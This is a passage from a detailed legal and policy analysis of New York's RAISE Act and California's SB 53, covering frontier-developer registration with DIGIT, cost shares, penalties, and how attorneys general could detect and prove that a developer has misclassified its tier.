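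A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. The act contains no procedure for leaving the register. Suppose a company registers on 1 January 2027 because it earned $900 million in 2026, and then earns $400 million in 2027. It stops being a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, but its statement isn't due for renewal for another year. Unless DIGIT provides a way to withdraw, the list could show the company as large throughout 2028.

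### DIGIT and the RAISE Portal

The act refers only to an "office" within the Department of Financial Services. Governor Hochul named the office DIGIT and gave it a wider purpose. EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, a reposted release from her office, describes DIGIT as a central body for digital safety whose first task is to regulate large frontier developers.

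DIGIT is a very new regulator. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced that registration would start in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that she also appointed Marc Gilman, DIGIT's first full-time hire, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. The act was due to take effect about three months later. Department staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law, and WRFA adds that more full-time staff were to follow.

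The law firm Jones Walker, writing about the December 2025 version of the act, considered the choice of department an important difference from California because the department has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. The department earned that reputation mainly with banks, insurers and other financial companies that need its license. It knows who those companies are and can examine their books. AI developers don't need a license, so DIGIT starts without either advantage.

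DIGIT opened the RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports, citing the department. To register, according to the National Law Review, a developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that its user has authority to act for the company, and submits the required information. The department directs large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027. Registration was not mandatory in November, although Infobae's September article described it that way, because section 1428 has no force until the act takes effect. The November opening gave developers seven weeks to register early.

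The department has also issued guidance on later filings, which makes the quarterly internal-use summaries due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. A developer's summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April, unless the developer had agreed on another schedule with DIGIT.

The National Law Review cites only guidance for these points, not a regulation. Guidance tells developers how the department reads the law. A developer can dispute that reading in court but must follow a valid regulation. New York also requires at least 60 days of public comment on an ordinary regulation. Even if DIGIT had proposed one on the day it opened the portal, it could have adopted it by 1 January only as an emergency rule.

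The companies that registered in the portal's first days are not publicly known. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), published on 12 November, found no registrant named in the state's announcement and noted that the portal is behind a login. News reports name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but that is not evidence that either had registered by then.

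### Who pays for the office?

The department must divide the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs, among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The act doesn't say what the shares should be in proportion to. The department already charges insurers for its work according to the premiums they collect, so it might use revenue here, but it could also charge every developer the same amount.

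The choice matters a lot to the smaller companies. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for carrying out the act at $10.4 million, to pay for computer systems and staff. If that figure is right and the department recovers all of it from three hypothetical developers with group revenues of $400 billion, $40 billion and $1 billion, the bills would be:

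| Group revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $3.47 million | $9.43 million |
| $40 billion | $3.47 million | $943,000 |
| $1 billion | $3.47 million | $24,000 |

A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would have a good financial reason to look for a reading of "gross revenues" that kept it below the threshold if shares were equal, but almost none if they were based on revenue.

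Dividing the costs also gives registered developers a reason to care whether their competitors register. If six developers should register and only five do, each of the five pays $2.08 million in equal shares instead of $1.73 million. The extra $350,000 is small for a company of that size, but it might be enough for its lawyers to write to DIGIT about the missing competitor. Registered developers may also know more than DIGIT does about which competitors are training very large models.

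### What happens to a developer that doesn't register?

After giving notice and holding a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. It can also collect an amount equal to the assessments the developer owes. The same daily fine applies to a developer that fails to correct false information in its statement.

A year's fine comes to $365,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every six and a half hours. Whether the fine deters a developer depends partly on its assessment. Suppose a developer's share of the costs is $2 million. If it stays off the register for a year and DIGIT finds out, it pays that share plus the fine, or $2.365 million. On those figures alone, registering is cheaper only if DIGIT has a better than 85% chance of finding out. If the developer's share is $24,000, a 6% chance is enough.

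That calculation leaves out much, including damage to the company's reputation and the cost of meeting a large developer's duties. DIGIT can also impose its fine on top of any other penalty under the act. The Attorney General could argue that an unfiled disclosure statement is a required document that the developer failed to "transmit", which would expose the developer to the much larger civil penalties.

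The act's good-faith exception doesn't cover a failure to register. A developer that didn't register because of an innocent mistake about an affiliate's revenue would therefore be liable for the daily fine. DIGIT "may" impose the fine, so it could choose not to.

Two parts of the penalty clause could be disputed at a hearing. The clause applies to a person who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act doesn't define. A court would probably take it to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, because otherwise the clause would have no effect. The start date of the fine for false information is also unclear. If a developer files a false list of owners on 1 January 2027 and corrects it on 1 July, the fine could be $181,000, counted from the filing. It could also be nothing, if "fails to correct" covers only the time after the developer learns of the error.

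The state has not explained how it will use these powers. Infobae reported in November that New York could act against companies that failed to register, but that a spokeswoman gave no details.

### What can outsiders learn from the list?

A company on the list has accepted, on a known date, that it is a large frontier developer. After registering, it would struggle to argue that it didn't owe New York a framework or quarterly summaries. Because California uses the same computing and revenue tests, its Attorney General could also cite the New York filing as evidence that SB 53 covers the company. The company could answer that it had registered only as a precaution, but it would have to explain which test it thought it didn't meet.

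A company's absence from the list is harder to interpret. The company may have trained no model above 10^26 operations, it may have revenue below $500 million or no frontier model in New York, or it may have broken the law. DIGIT doesn't have to publish a reason for an absence, and the act sets no date for the first list or schedule for updating it.

A company's absence from the register is most informative when the company is well known. If Google or OpenAI were missing in February 2027, journalists would ask why, and neither company could plausibly answer that its revenue was too low. Absence is least informative for a company with undisclosed training runs and revenue of around $500 million, because few outsiders would expect to see its name or notice that it was missing. This is also the kind of company most likely to misclassify itself.

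The list does make mass non-compliance visible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that companies may all decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. In New York, that would produce an empty or nearly empty list on an official website.

It is unclear how much else DIGIT will publish. The act excludes developers' contact details from the published list, which suggests that DIGIT may include the rest of the statement, including the developers' owners. Even if it doesn't, someone could request a statement under New York's public-records law, because the act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from that law but not disclosure statements. The developer would then have to rely on the ordinary exemptions, such as the one for commercial information whose release would harm its competitive position.

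### Must a developer tell anyone that it is not covered?

The RAISE Act doesn't require a company to report that it has assessed itself against the coverage tests and concluded that it falls outside them. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to register either, so DIGIT might first hear from such a developer when it reports a critical safety incident.

The Department of Financial Services handles this differently in its cybersecurity regulation, which has exemptions for small businesses, among others. A company that claims an exemption must file a notice within 30 days of deciding that it qualifies. The department therefore has a dated statement from the companies that claim to be outside the main rules as well as from those inside them. This is easier to arrange for financial companies because the department licenses them and can notice when one has filed nothing.

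### Can DIGIT question an unregistered company?

DIGIT can write to an unregistered company, but the act doesn't require the company to answer. A registered developer names contacts who must receive inquiries from government bodies, and an unregistered company has named none. The act also doesn't give DIGIT the power to inspect training logs or demand accounts. The department has general investigative powers under other laws, but legislators designed those mainly for financial companies and products, and the RAISE Act doesn't mention them. It is uncertain whether they extend to an AI developer.

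DIGIT's best option may be the penalty hearing. The penalty clause applies to "any person" who operates in New York without a required statement, so DIGIT can begin a case against a company that has never registered. Under New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, the hearing officer can subpoena documents at either side's request, which could reveal the company's revenue and operation counts. But the side that starts the case normally has to prove it, so DIGIT would need enough outside evidence to justify a hearing before it could see the company's records. It could also refer its suspicions to the Attorney General, who is setting up a unit to enforce the act.

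New York's new research center at Binghamton University probably can't fill the gap. Hochul said at its launch that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word". Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute to the center's work, but that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. A developer that wrongly treats itself as small discloses less, so the center would have less to examine.

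### Could DIGIT change this by regulation?

Section 1429 gives DIGIT its rule-making power and lets DIGIT consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The examples in that section are not exhaustive.

DIGIT might use this clause to make every frontier developer file a one-page notice of its tier. The clause isn't limited to large developers, and a notice would take very little work. But legislators decided that only large developers should register, and the rule would partly undo that decision by extending a form of registration to everyone else. New York's highest court applied a similar limit on agencies in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down smoking restrictions because a state health council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A notice rule would also be hard to enforce, since the act provides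 no civil penalty against a frontier developer that isn't large.

DIGIT would have a weaker legal basis for a rule covering companies that claim to have trained no frontier model. The act places no duties on those companies, so DIGIT would be regulating companies outside the act to verify their claims.

Under the State Administrative Procedure Act, a developer that is unsure of its status can already ask an agency for a declaratory ruling on whether a statute that the agency enforces applies to it. DIGIT enforces the registration requirement, so a laboratory could describe its shareholder agreements and ask whether a 20% investor's revenue counts towards its own. DIGIT could decline to rule. If it did rule, its answer would bind it unless a court set the ruling aside, and other developers would learn how it reads the definition. The ruling would not bind the Attorney General, and the request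 would show the state where the developer's case was weakest, so a company that was fairly confident of escaping notice would have little reason to ask.

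## How could an attorney general detect a wrong classification?

Neither attorney general receives a list of training runs or a statement of every developer's revenue, so an investigation has to start with something that looks wrong from outside the company. For example, a privately held laboratory might release a very capable chatbot after using a cluster of about 50,000 chips, yet publish no framework or transparency report and not appear on DIGIT's list. The laboratory may have stayed below 10^26 operations and so broken neither law, or it may be a large frontier developer that has misclassified itself.

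To win a civil penalty, the attorney general must show that the laboratory exceeds both the computing threshold and the revenue threshold. Revenue is usually easier to check. If an investigator finds that the laboratory and its affiliates had only $200 million in revenue, the investigator does not need to check computing, because neither act provides a civil penalty against a developer below the revenue threshold.

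### What might raise suspicion?

In New York, a company's absence from DIGIT's list, a tip from a competitor, or an incident report from a frontier developer could prompt an investigation. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires DIGIT to consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General. A company that files one has largely conceded that it meets the computing test, so if it isn't on the list, the remaining question is whether its revenue is high enough that it should be.

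Evidence may also come from an unrelated investigation. The new AI unit in the New York Attorney General's office will give technical help to other investigations, and Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) concludes that AI issues may therefore come up in them. For example, lawyers investigating a data breach at the laboratory might find its chip contracts.

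Tests of the chatbot itself are weaker evidence. The Binghamton center's researchers will test AI systems independently, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. If they found that the laboratory's model matched rivals trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, an investigator would have reason to ask how. But the laboratory might have better training methods or have distilled somebody else's model.

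### What can outsiders learn about revenue?

If the laboratory or its parent is listed on an American stock exchange, an investigator can check the audited revenue in its annual report within minutes. Some countries, including Britain, also require private companies to publish accounts, so a British subsidiary's sales may be public even when its American parent's are not.

A private American company discloses much less. When it raises money from investors without a public offering, it usually files a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. On the form, the company can select a revenue range or decline to answer. The highest range is "over $100,000,000", so even an accurate answer doesn't distinguish a company with $150 million in revenue from one with $900 million.

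A private company's revenue can become public if the company goes public, because its prospectus must include audited accounts for earlier years. A laboratory that treated itself as small in 2027 and filed for a public offering in 2028 would have to publish its 2026 revenue, which determined its tier in 2027. A company that hopes to go public therefore has a good reason to classify itself correctly.

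Fundraising documents are more useful than Form D, but they're private. Investors and lenders normally ask for detailed accounts, and a company that lies to them risks a fraud case. Journalists sometimes obtain these documents but often report annualized figures instead of calendar-year revenue.

An attorney general would do better to seek a company's audited accounts than its tax returns, because the accounts are easier to get and more likely to follow the calendar year and the corporate group that the test refers to. Tax returns could also help, because California taxes a multistate company according to the fraction of its sales made in the state, so the company has to calculate its total sales. But federal law and both states' tax laws keep returns confidential, with limited exceptions, none of which obviously covers enforcing an AI transparency law. An attorney general could demand the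 company's own copies, though courts in both states are reluctant to order companies to hand over tax returns when other documents would do.

### How well can outsiders estimate computing?

A developer that publishes its model's size and training data gives outsiders what they need for the 6ND formula. When it doesn't, they can start from the hardware:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

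Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure, about 10^15 operations a second for an Nvidia H100 using 16-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips achieve in training. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

If the laboratory ran 50,000 such chips for 60 days at 40% utilization, the estimate is:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

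The laboratory appears to be 4% over the threshold. Small changes to the assumptions reverse that result:

| Assumption changed | Estimated operations | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 35% utilization instead of 40% | 9.1 × 10^25 | No |
| 57 days instead of 60 | 9.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 48,000 chips instead of 50,000 | 9.95 × 10^25 | No |
| 8-bit numbers, at twice the peak speed | 2.07 × 10^26 | Yes |

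With 50,000 chips running for 60 days, the estimate reaches the threshold at 38.6% utilization. Meta, which had complete records, reported utilization between 38% and 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, depending on how it set up the chips. An outsider can't expect to estimate the utilization of somebody else's cluster to within a narrower range.

Llama also gives a rough check on the method. Meta reported that training took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 17% more than Meta's reported 3.8 × 10^25. An error of 17% wouldn't matter for a model at 5 × 10^26, but it is four times the laboratory's margin. This check also used the developer's own chip-hours, a figure that an investigator would normally have to guess.

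The number of chips may be the easiest part to find. Companies publicize their clusters, suppliers announce big orders, and satellite photographs show buildings and cooling equipment. Power use also helps indicate the number. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, 50,000 chips need 70 megawatts. Records of grid connections and permits for backup generators are often public and can show whether a site could supply that much.

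Power records are better at ruling companies out. A site with 7 megawatts can run about 5,000 of these chips, which would take 19 months to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. A company with only that site is very unlikely to have trained a frontier model there, though it could have rented chips elsewhere.

Finding out what the chips were doing is harder. A cluster uses power whether it is training a model, running small experiments or answering customers' questions. The laboratory could have used its 60 days to train three separate models of about 3.5 × 10^25 operations each, none of them a frontier model. The dates are uncertain too. If the cluster opened in January and the chatbot appeared in July, training might have lasted 60 days or 150, and at 150 days the total would be 2.6 × 10^26.

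Cloud records would remove some of this uncertainty if the laboratory rents its chips. The bill for the hypothetical run would show 72 million chip-hours, with dates, but might not show which model the laboratory trained. Outsiders can't see the bill. Federal privacy law restricts what cloud companies may give a government about their customers, so an attorney general may find it simpler to demand the bill from the laboratory.

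An estimate of 1.04 × 10^26 operations therefore can't prove that the laboratory passed the threshold, but it justifies asking for the logs. An estimate of 5 × 10^26 is much stronger evidence, since no plausible error in utilization would bring it below 10^26. Even then, the attorney general would have to show that the laboratory used at least 10^26 of those operations on a single model.

### What can each attorney general demand before suing?

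The California and New York attorneys general can both issue subpoenas before filing a lawsuit. They have this power under older, general laws, not under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which contain no subpoena powers.

California's *Government Code section 11180* lets the head of a state department investigate subjects under the department's jurisdiction, and *section 11181* lets the department head inspect and copy records, send written questions, and issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that the Attorney General has these powers as head of the Department of Justice and can use them without a formal hearing under way.

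*Brovelli* was an antitrust case, and the court relied on the Attorney General's role in enforcing the statutes involved. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, so the same reasoning should apply. If a company refuses to comply, California's *Government Code section 11187* allows the Attorney General to ask a court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt.

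District attorneys can use the same powers when they reasonably believe that a company has violated California's Unfair Competition Law, according to an opinion by the California Attorney General. They can't use these powers to collect SB 53's own penalties.

The New York Attorney General's main power comes from section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" and "persistent fraud or illegality" in business. In *Prestige Sewing Stores of Queens Inc v Lefkowitz* (1967), Justice Abraham Gellinoff quoted the section's authorization "to take proof", determine the relevant facts and issue subpoenas before going to court. The company argued that the Attorney General first needed proof of repeated fraud, but Gellinoff rejected this, relying on an earlier decision by New York's highest court that allowed subpoenas to find out whether a business was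 complying with the law.

The Attorney General may not know whether a company is a large frontier developer until its records arrive. Section 63(12) applies to "any person", so the Attorney General doesn't have to settle that question before sending a subpoena. The RAISE Act also leaves rights and remedies under existing law intact. A large frontier developer that operates for months without a framework is breaking the law throughout that time, which seems to count as "persistent" illegality, though it could object that one missing document is neither "repeated" nor "persistent".

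A company in either state can ask a court to cancel or narrow a subpoena. The court will want to know whether the attorney general has authority over the subject and whether the documents are relevant. New York courts also look for some factual basis for the inquiry, and an imperfect hardware estimate could supply it. A demand for every document about AI would be easy to attack. A better one might ask the hypothetical laboratory for:

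- logs showing the chips, dates and utilization for every training run above 10^25 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning;
- cloud bills and chip leases for the same period;
- accounts for the preceding calendar year, for the laboratory and every company under common control with it;
- shareholder agreements and contracts that might give someone control;
- any coverage memorandum.

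The laboratory might withhold the memorandum if a lawyer wrote it, because communications made to obtain legal advice are usually privileged. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the laboratory would still have to provide the logs and accounts.

An attorney general can also subpoena others, including investors, auditors and chip suppliers. A bigger obstacle is that some companies are abroad. A company in Paris with no office or staff in the United States might be able to ignore California's Attorney General more easily than one in San Francisco could. The attorney general might then need help from a foreign court, which could be slow and might fail.

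### Proving the case in court

An attorney general who sues for a civil penalty normally has to prove that each element is more likely true than not. For the hypothetical laboratory, that means showing that the model is a foundation model, that the laboratory exceeds the computing and revenue thresholds, and that a required document is missing.

Once the logs and accounts are in evidence, most of the factual uncertainty disappears, but it may still be unclear which operations legally count. Suppose the logs show that the laboratory's chips achieved 37% utilization, counting only the operations in the standard formula. That gives a total of 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. But if the chips also recalculated intermediate results throughout training, they performed up to 1.28 × 10^26 operations. Even if both sides agreed on every fact, the judge would still have to decide whether the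 repeated calculations count.

The logs may also no longer exist, because neither act requires developers to keep records of training runs. Once a company reasonably expects an investigation or lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant documents, and a court can penalize it for destroying them. A company that routinely deleted its logs before that point might face no consequences.

In California, the state generally has only one year to sue for a statutory penalty owed to it. The Attorney General could argue that a developer commits a continuing violation for as long as its framework is missing. That argument is weaker for a missed incident report, which was due on a particular day.

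### Who would do the work?

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise to the rest of the office. The unit will be part of the office's Economic Justice Division, and its head is Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in that division.

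The unit will have many other duties, including helping to enforce laws on chatbots and suicide, chatbot features for children, and intimate images, and working on scams, privacy and cybersecurity. Problems in those areas have individual victims who complain. But a laboratory that misstates its tier may not have harmed anyone yet, so the unit will probably have to look for such cases itself.

New York's AI enforcement unit was still building its team six weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a local news report. Coverage of the launch gives no headcount or budget for the unit. Finance.ua reports a $10.4 million budget, but that is for DIGIT's work and doesn't show what the Attorney General can spend.

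Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the office was trying to hire attorneys. Lawyers can apply the revenue test with an accountant's help, but the computing test requires someone who can read a training log and notice if a month of reinforcement learning is missing. The office could hire outside experts for a single case, but it would need some expertise of its own to decide which cases to pursue.

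Legal 500 describes ASSET as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted only to AI. If that is right, California had no direct counterpart in November 2026, although its Attorney General could assign lawyers from existing teams. SB 53 doesn't create an enforcement unit, and it passed without an appropriation. California has some relevant expertise at OES, which Michael Chen joined after co-writing the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53. But OES can't sue under the act, and its formal role is to receive reports rather than look for developers that should have filed them.

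### Could employees reveal the numbers?

The Attorney General would have to estimate what the hypothetical laboratory's accountants already know about its revenue and what its infrastructure engineers already know about how many chips ran and for how long. However, SB 53's special protections apply only to covered employees, whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents.

An accountant almost certainly falls outside that definition. So does an engineer who keeps the training cluster running, unless the job also involves safety. A security engineer who protects the model's weights probably qualifies, because some thefts of weights are critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who is eligible.

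Covered employees can report a violation of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and the developer can't punish them or use a contract to stop them. They can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues.

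Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It bars employers from retaliating against employees who tell a government agency, or someone at work with authority to deal with the problem, about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The California Legislature expressly preserved this protection for employees outside SB 53's definition, including when they report violations of SB 53 itself.

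California's general whistleblower law protects most reports of misclassification that SB 53's own whistleblower provisions leave out. A large frontier developer without a framework has violated SB 53, so its accountant can report it to the Attorney General with legal protection. SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee does more harm in other cases, such as when an engineer outside the safety team sees a danger that doesn't violate any law.

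An accountant who knows that revenue was $620 million may not know how many operations were used to train the model, and an engineer who knows that number may never have seen the accounts. Neither fact alone shows a violation. The accountant needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, but a cautious person might not want to risk a career on half the evidence. Neither law clearly protects an employee who goes to a journalist instead.

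A company's mistake about its classification also makes reporting harder. A company that thinks it is small probably won't set up the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires of large developers. A company that thinks it has never trained a frontier model won't tell its safety staff about their rights under the act. The employees would still have those rights, but they might not know it.

Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. It is in some ways broader than SB 53 because it also protects former employees and many independent contractors, whatever their role. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, but exceptions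 include cases where they reasonably fear that the employer will destroy evidence.

In September 2026, James also issued an alert to the whole industry, urging workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through her office's confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. One tip with the right spreadsheet attached could be more useful than months of studying power permits.

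From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymized, aggregated information each year about covered employees' reports. It doesn't have to include reports from accountants and other employees who aren't covered, so it may leave out the people most likely to know about a misclassification.

### Is this enough verification?

SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance, so Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warns that the state may enforce it only in "fairly egregious cases". ARI was mainly concerned with whether companies keep the promises in their frameworks, but the objection applies at least as well to whether companies correctly decide if the law covers them. A company that wrongly considers itself exempt publishes no framework for the public to read and criticize.

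Ziosi and her co-authors defend SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, partly because companies hold much of the technical expertise. They also see the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policies. On this view, a state that waited until it could check everything would learn much less in the meantime.

That is a good argument for relying on companies' expertise in managing risk, but a less convincing one for letting them decide whether they are covered. Counting operations and adding up revenue don't require the state to judge how dangerous a model is, and the state could ask for both numbers without dictating how companies run safety tests. Ziosi and her co-authors also accept that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models.

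Supporters can also point out that the existing tools work best on the companies that matter most. A developer with billions in revenue and a model several times over the threshold would find it hard to hide from competitors, employees and journalists. The hypothetical laboratory's status, by contrast, was uncertain only because it was so close to 10^26 operations. But the example also supports ARI's prediction about egregious cases. An attorney general could detect a developer at 5 × 10^26 operations with public information and a few subpoenas, while one at 1.04 × 10^26 might never attract enough suspicion for anyone to ask for its logs.

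## What are the penalties for false statements and wrong classification?

A large frontier developer that violates SB 53 can owe California up to $1 million per violation. Under section 1427 of the RAISE Act, New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both penalty clauses cover the same four failures: not publishing or submitting a required document, not reporting an incident, not following the developer's own framework, and making a prohibited false statement. A large developer that misclassifies itself may never have made a false statement, but it has almost certainly failed to publish a required document.

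### The two rules on false statements

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about carrying out or complying with its framework. The New York State Senate copied both rules from California.

Neither rule is limited to formal documents, so a developer could break either in a transparency report, an interview or a sales call. A start-up would break the first rule if it told customers that outside experts had found no biological-weapons risk when nobody had tested for it. A large developer would break the second if it announced that its safety committee had approved a release, as its framework required, when the committee had never met.

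A statement can be misleading even if every word is true. For example, a developer might write that "an independent laboratory tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks" and leave out that the laboratory found the model alarmingly good at them.

Neither law defines "materially". In securities law, the US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A court would probably adapt that test to a reasonable reader who wants to know how dangerous a model is. Under that test, a developer's claim to have run 510 tests when it had run 500 would probably not be a material misstatement, but a claim that its safeguards blocked 98% of dangerous requests when they blocked 70% would be.

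Both laws make an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. If engineers checked a test result in the normal way and missed a software bug, the exception would protect a spokesperson who repeated the result. A chief executive who sincerely called a model harmless without ever asking to see the test results would be acting in good faith, but probably not reasonably.

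The laws don't specify whose knowledge counts when a spokesperson honestly makes a claim that the safety team knows is false. A court would be unlikely to accept that a company acted reasonably if it kept its spokesperson uninformed. The developer would probably have to prove that the exception applies, as a party relying on an exception usually must.

### Is "our model is below 10^26 operations" a statement about catastrophic risk?

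Suppose a laboratory with $700 million in revenue writes on its website that it trained its model with fewer than 10^26 operations, but its logs show 1.3 × 10^26. The law prohibits this false statement only if it is about catastrophic risk or the management of that risk.

The laboratory could argue that it isn't, because an operation count describes how a company built its model, not the harm that the model could do. A model above the threshold may be harmless, and California's legislators acknowledged that one below it may be dangerous. They could also have banned false statements about coverage directly. New York's legislators came close to doing so by letting DIGIT fine a developer for false information in its disclosure statement. Courts also tend to read penalty clauses narrowly.

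An attorney general could reply that legislators chose 10^26 operations because they associated models of that size with catastrophic risk. A reader who knows the laws would therefore take the sentence to mean that the model isn't one that worried legislators, and that the laboratory doesn't need a framework to manage its risks. In California, the liberal-construction clause would support this broader reading.

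The laboratory has the better argument if the sentence stands alone in a technical paper, but context could change the result. If a journalist asks why the laboratory has no safety framework and the laboratory answers with the operation count, it is explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, or why it thinks it doesn't have to. A claim that the model is "too small to be dangerous" would clearly fall under the rule.

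The good-faith exception could still protect the laboratory. If the laboratory used the standard 6ND formula, got 9.6 × 10^25 operations and honestly believed that repeated calculations didn't count, its statement was probably reasonable. A coverage memorandum from that time would help prove this. The laboratory's defense would be much weaker if its engineers had warned that the total left out a month of reinforcement learning.

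A false statement about revenue has even less to do with catastrophic risk. If a developer announces sales of $450 million when it had $550 million, an attorney general would probably need a different law to punish the statement itself.

### Can a developer be penalized for an honest mistake about coverage?

An attorney general can avoid that argument by suing over the missing documents. If the laboratory is a large frontier developer, it had to publish a framework, and it didn't. The good-faith exception doesn't protect the laboratory because, in both the California and New York laws, it applies only to the rules on false statements. Neither penalty clause requires the state to prove that the developer knew the law covered it, so a company that honestly forgot to include a subsidiary's revenue is still liable.

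Honesty can reduce the penalty, because both laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation and neither sets a minimum. A court could fine a careful company $20,000 and a deceitful one $1 million for the same failure to publish a framework.

The developer might also argue that the Constitution requires fair notice, so a state can't punish someone under a rule whose meaning a careful reader couldn't work out. That argument would be serious in a dispute over whether repeated calculations count towards 10^26, but weak for a company that overlooked a subsidiary, since the definition of "affiliate" plainly includes subsidiaries.

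Neither law gives a developer time to correct a mistake before the state can sue. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group asked California for a "right to cure" of at least 60 days, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They argued that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive and could punish companies acting in good faith.

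That concern is reasonable for a late report or a missing web link, but a right to cure would cause a problem where developers decide their own coverage. A developer unsure whether the law covers it could publish nothing, wait for a letter from the Attorney General, and then publish within 60 days without paying a penalty, so it would have little reason to resolve the question itself.

### How much could a misclassified developer owe?

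A developer with revenue just above $500 million might wrongly treat itself as small, publish no framework, and release three models in a year, each with only the short, seven-item transparency report. If each document counts once, the missing framework and three deficient reports make four violations. At $1 million per violation, California's maximum penalty would be $4 million, or about 0.8% of the developer's revenue.

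The New York figure depends on what "subsequent violation" means. If it means any violation after the first, the maximum is $1 million + (3 × $3 million) = $10 million. But the developer could argue that the higher amount applies only to companies that offend again after a court has penalized them, making the maximum $4 million. The ordinary meaning of "subsequent" favors the Attorney General, who would seek the $10 million maximum, while the developer's reading fits the usual reason for punishing repeat offenders more heavily.

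| Maximum for the four violations | Total | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $40 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $4 million | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| New York, if "subsequent" means after an earlier penalty | $4 million | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| New York, if "subsequent" means any after the first | $10 million | 2% | 0.025% |
| Both states, on the higher New York figure | $14 million | 2.8% | 0.035% |

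A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $4 million in about 53 minutes, and $14 million in about three hours.

The developer might argue that it committed one violation rather than four. The extra summaries in a large developer's transparency report cover assessments made under its framework, so a developer with no framework could say that it had nothing to summarize. The Attorney General could answer that a company shouldn't be able to use one breach to excuse three others, and that each report still had to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

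If the developer assessed the catastrophic risk every quarter from its internal use of models but never sent the state a summary, it would commit four more violations a year, and California's maximum would rise to $8 million.

### Does each day or each reader count as a separate violation?

These sums are based on one violation per document, but neither law defines a violation. If every day without a framework counted as a separate violation, a year's delay would cost up to $365 million in California, or 73% of the smaller developer's revenue.

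A court is unlikely to count each day as a separate violation under the main penalty clauses, because legislators in both states have written daily penalties into other provisions. *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, part of California's 2024 law on identifying AI-generated content, treats each day of non-compliance as a "discrete violation" and sets the penalty at $5,000. In New York, the RAISE Act itself sets a daily fine for failing to register. A court would probably infer that the omission from the main clauses was deliberate.

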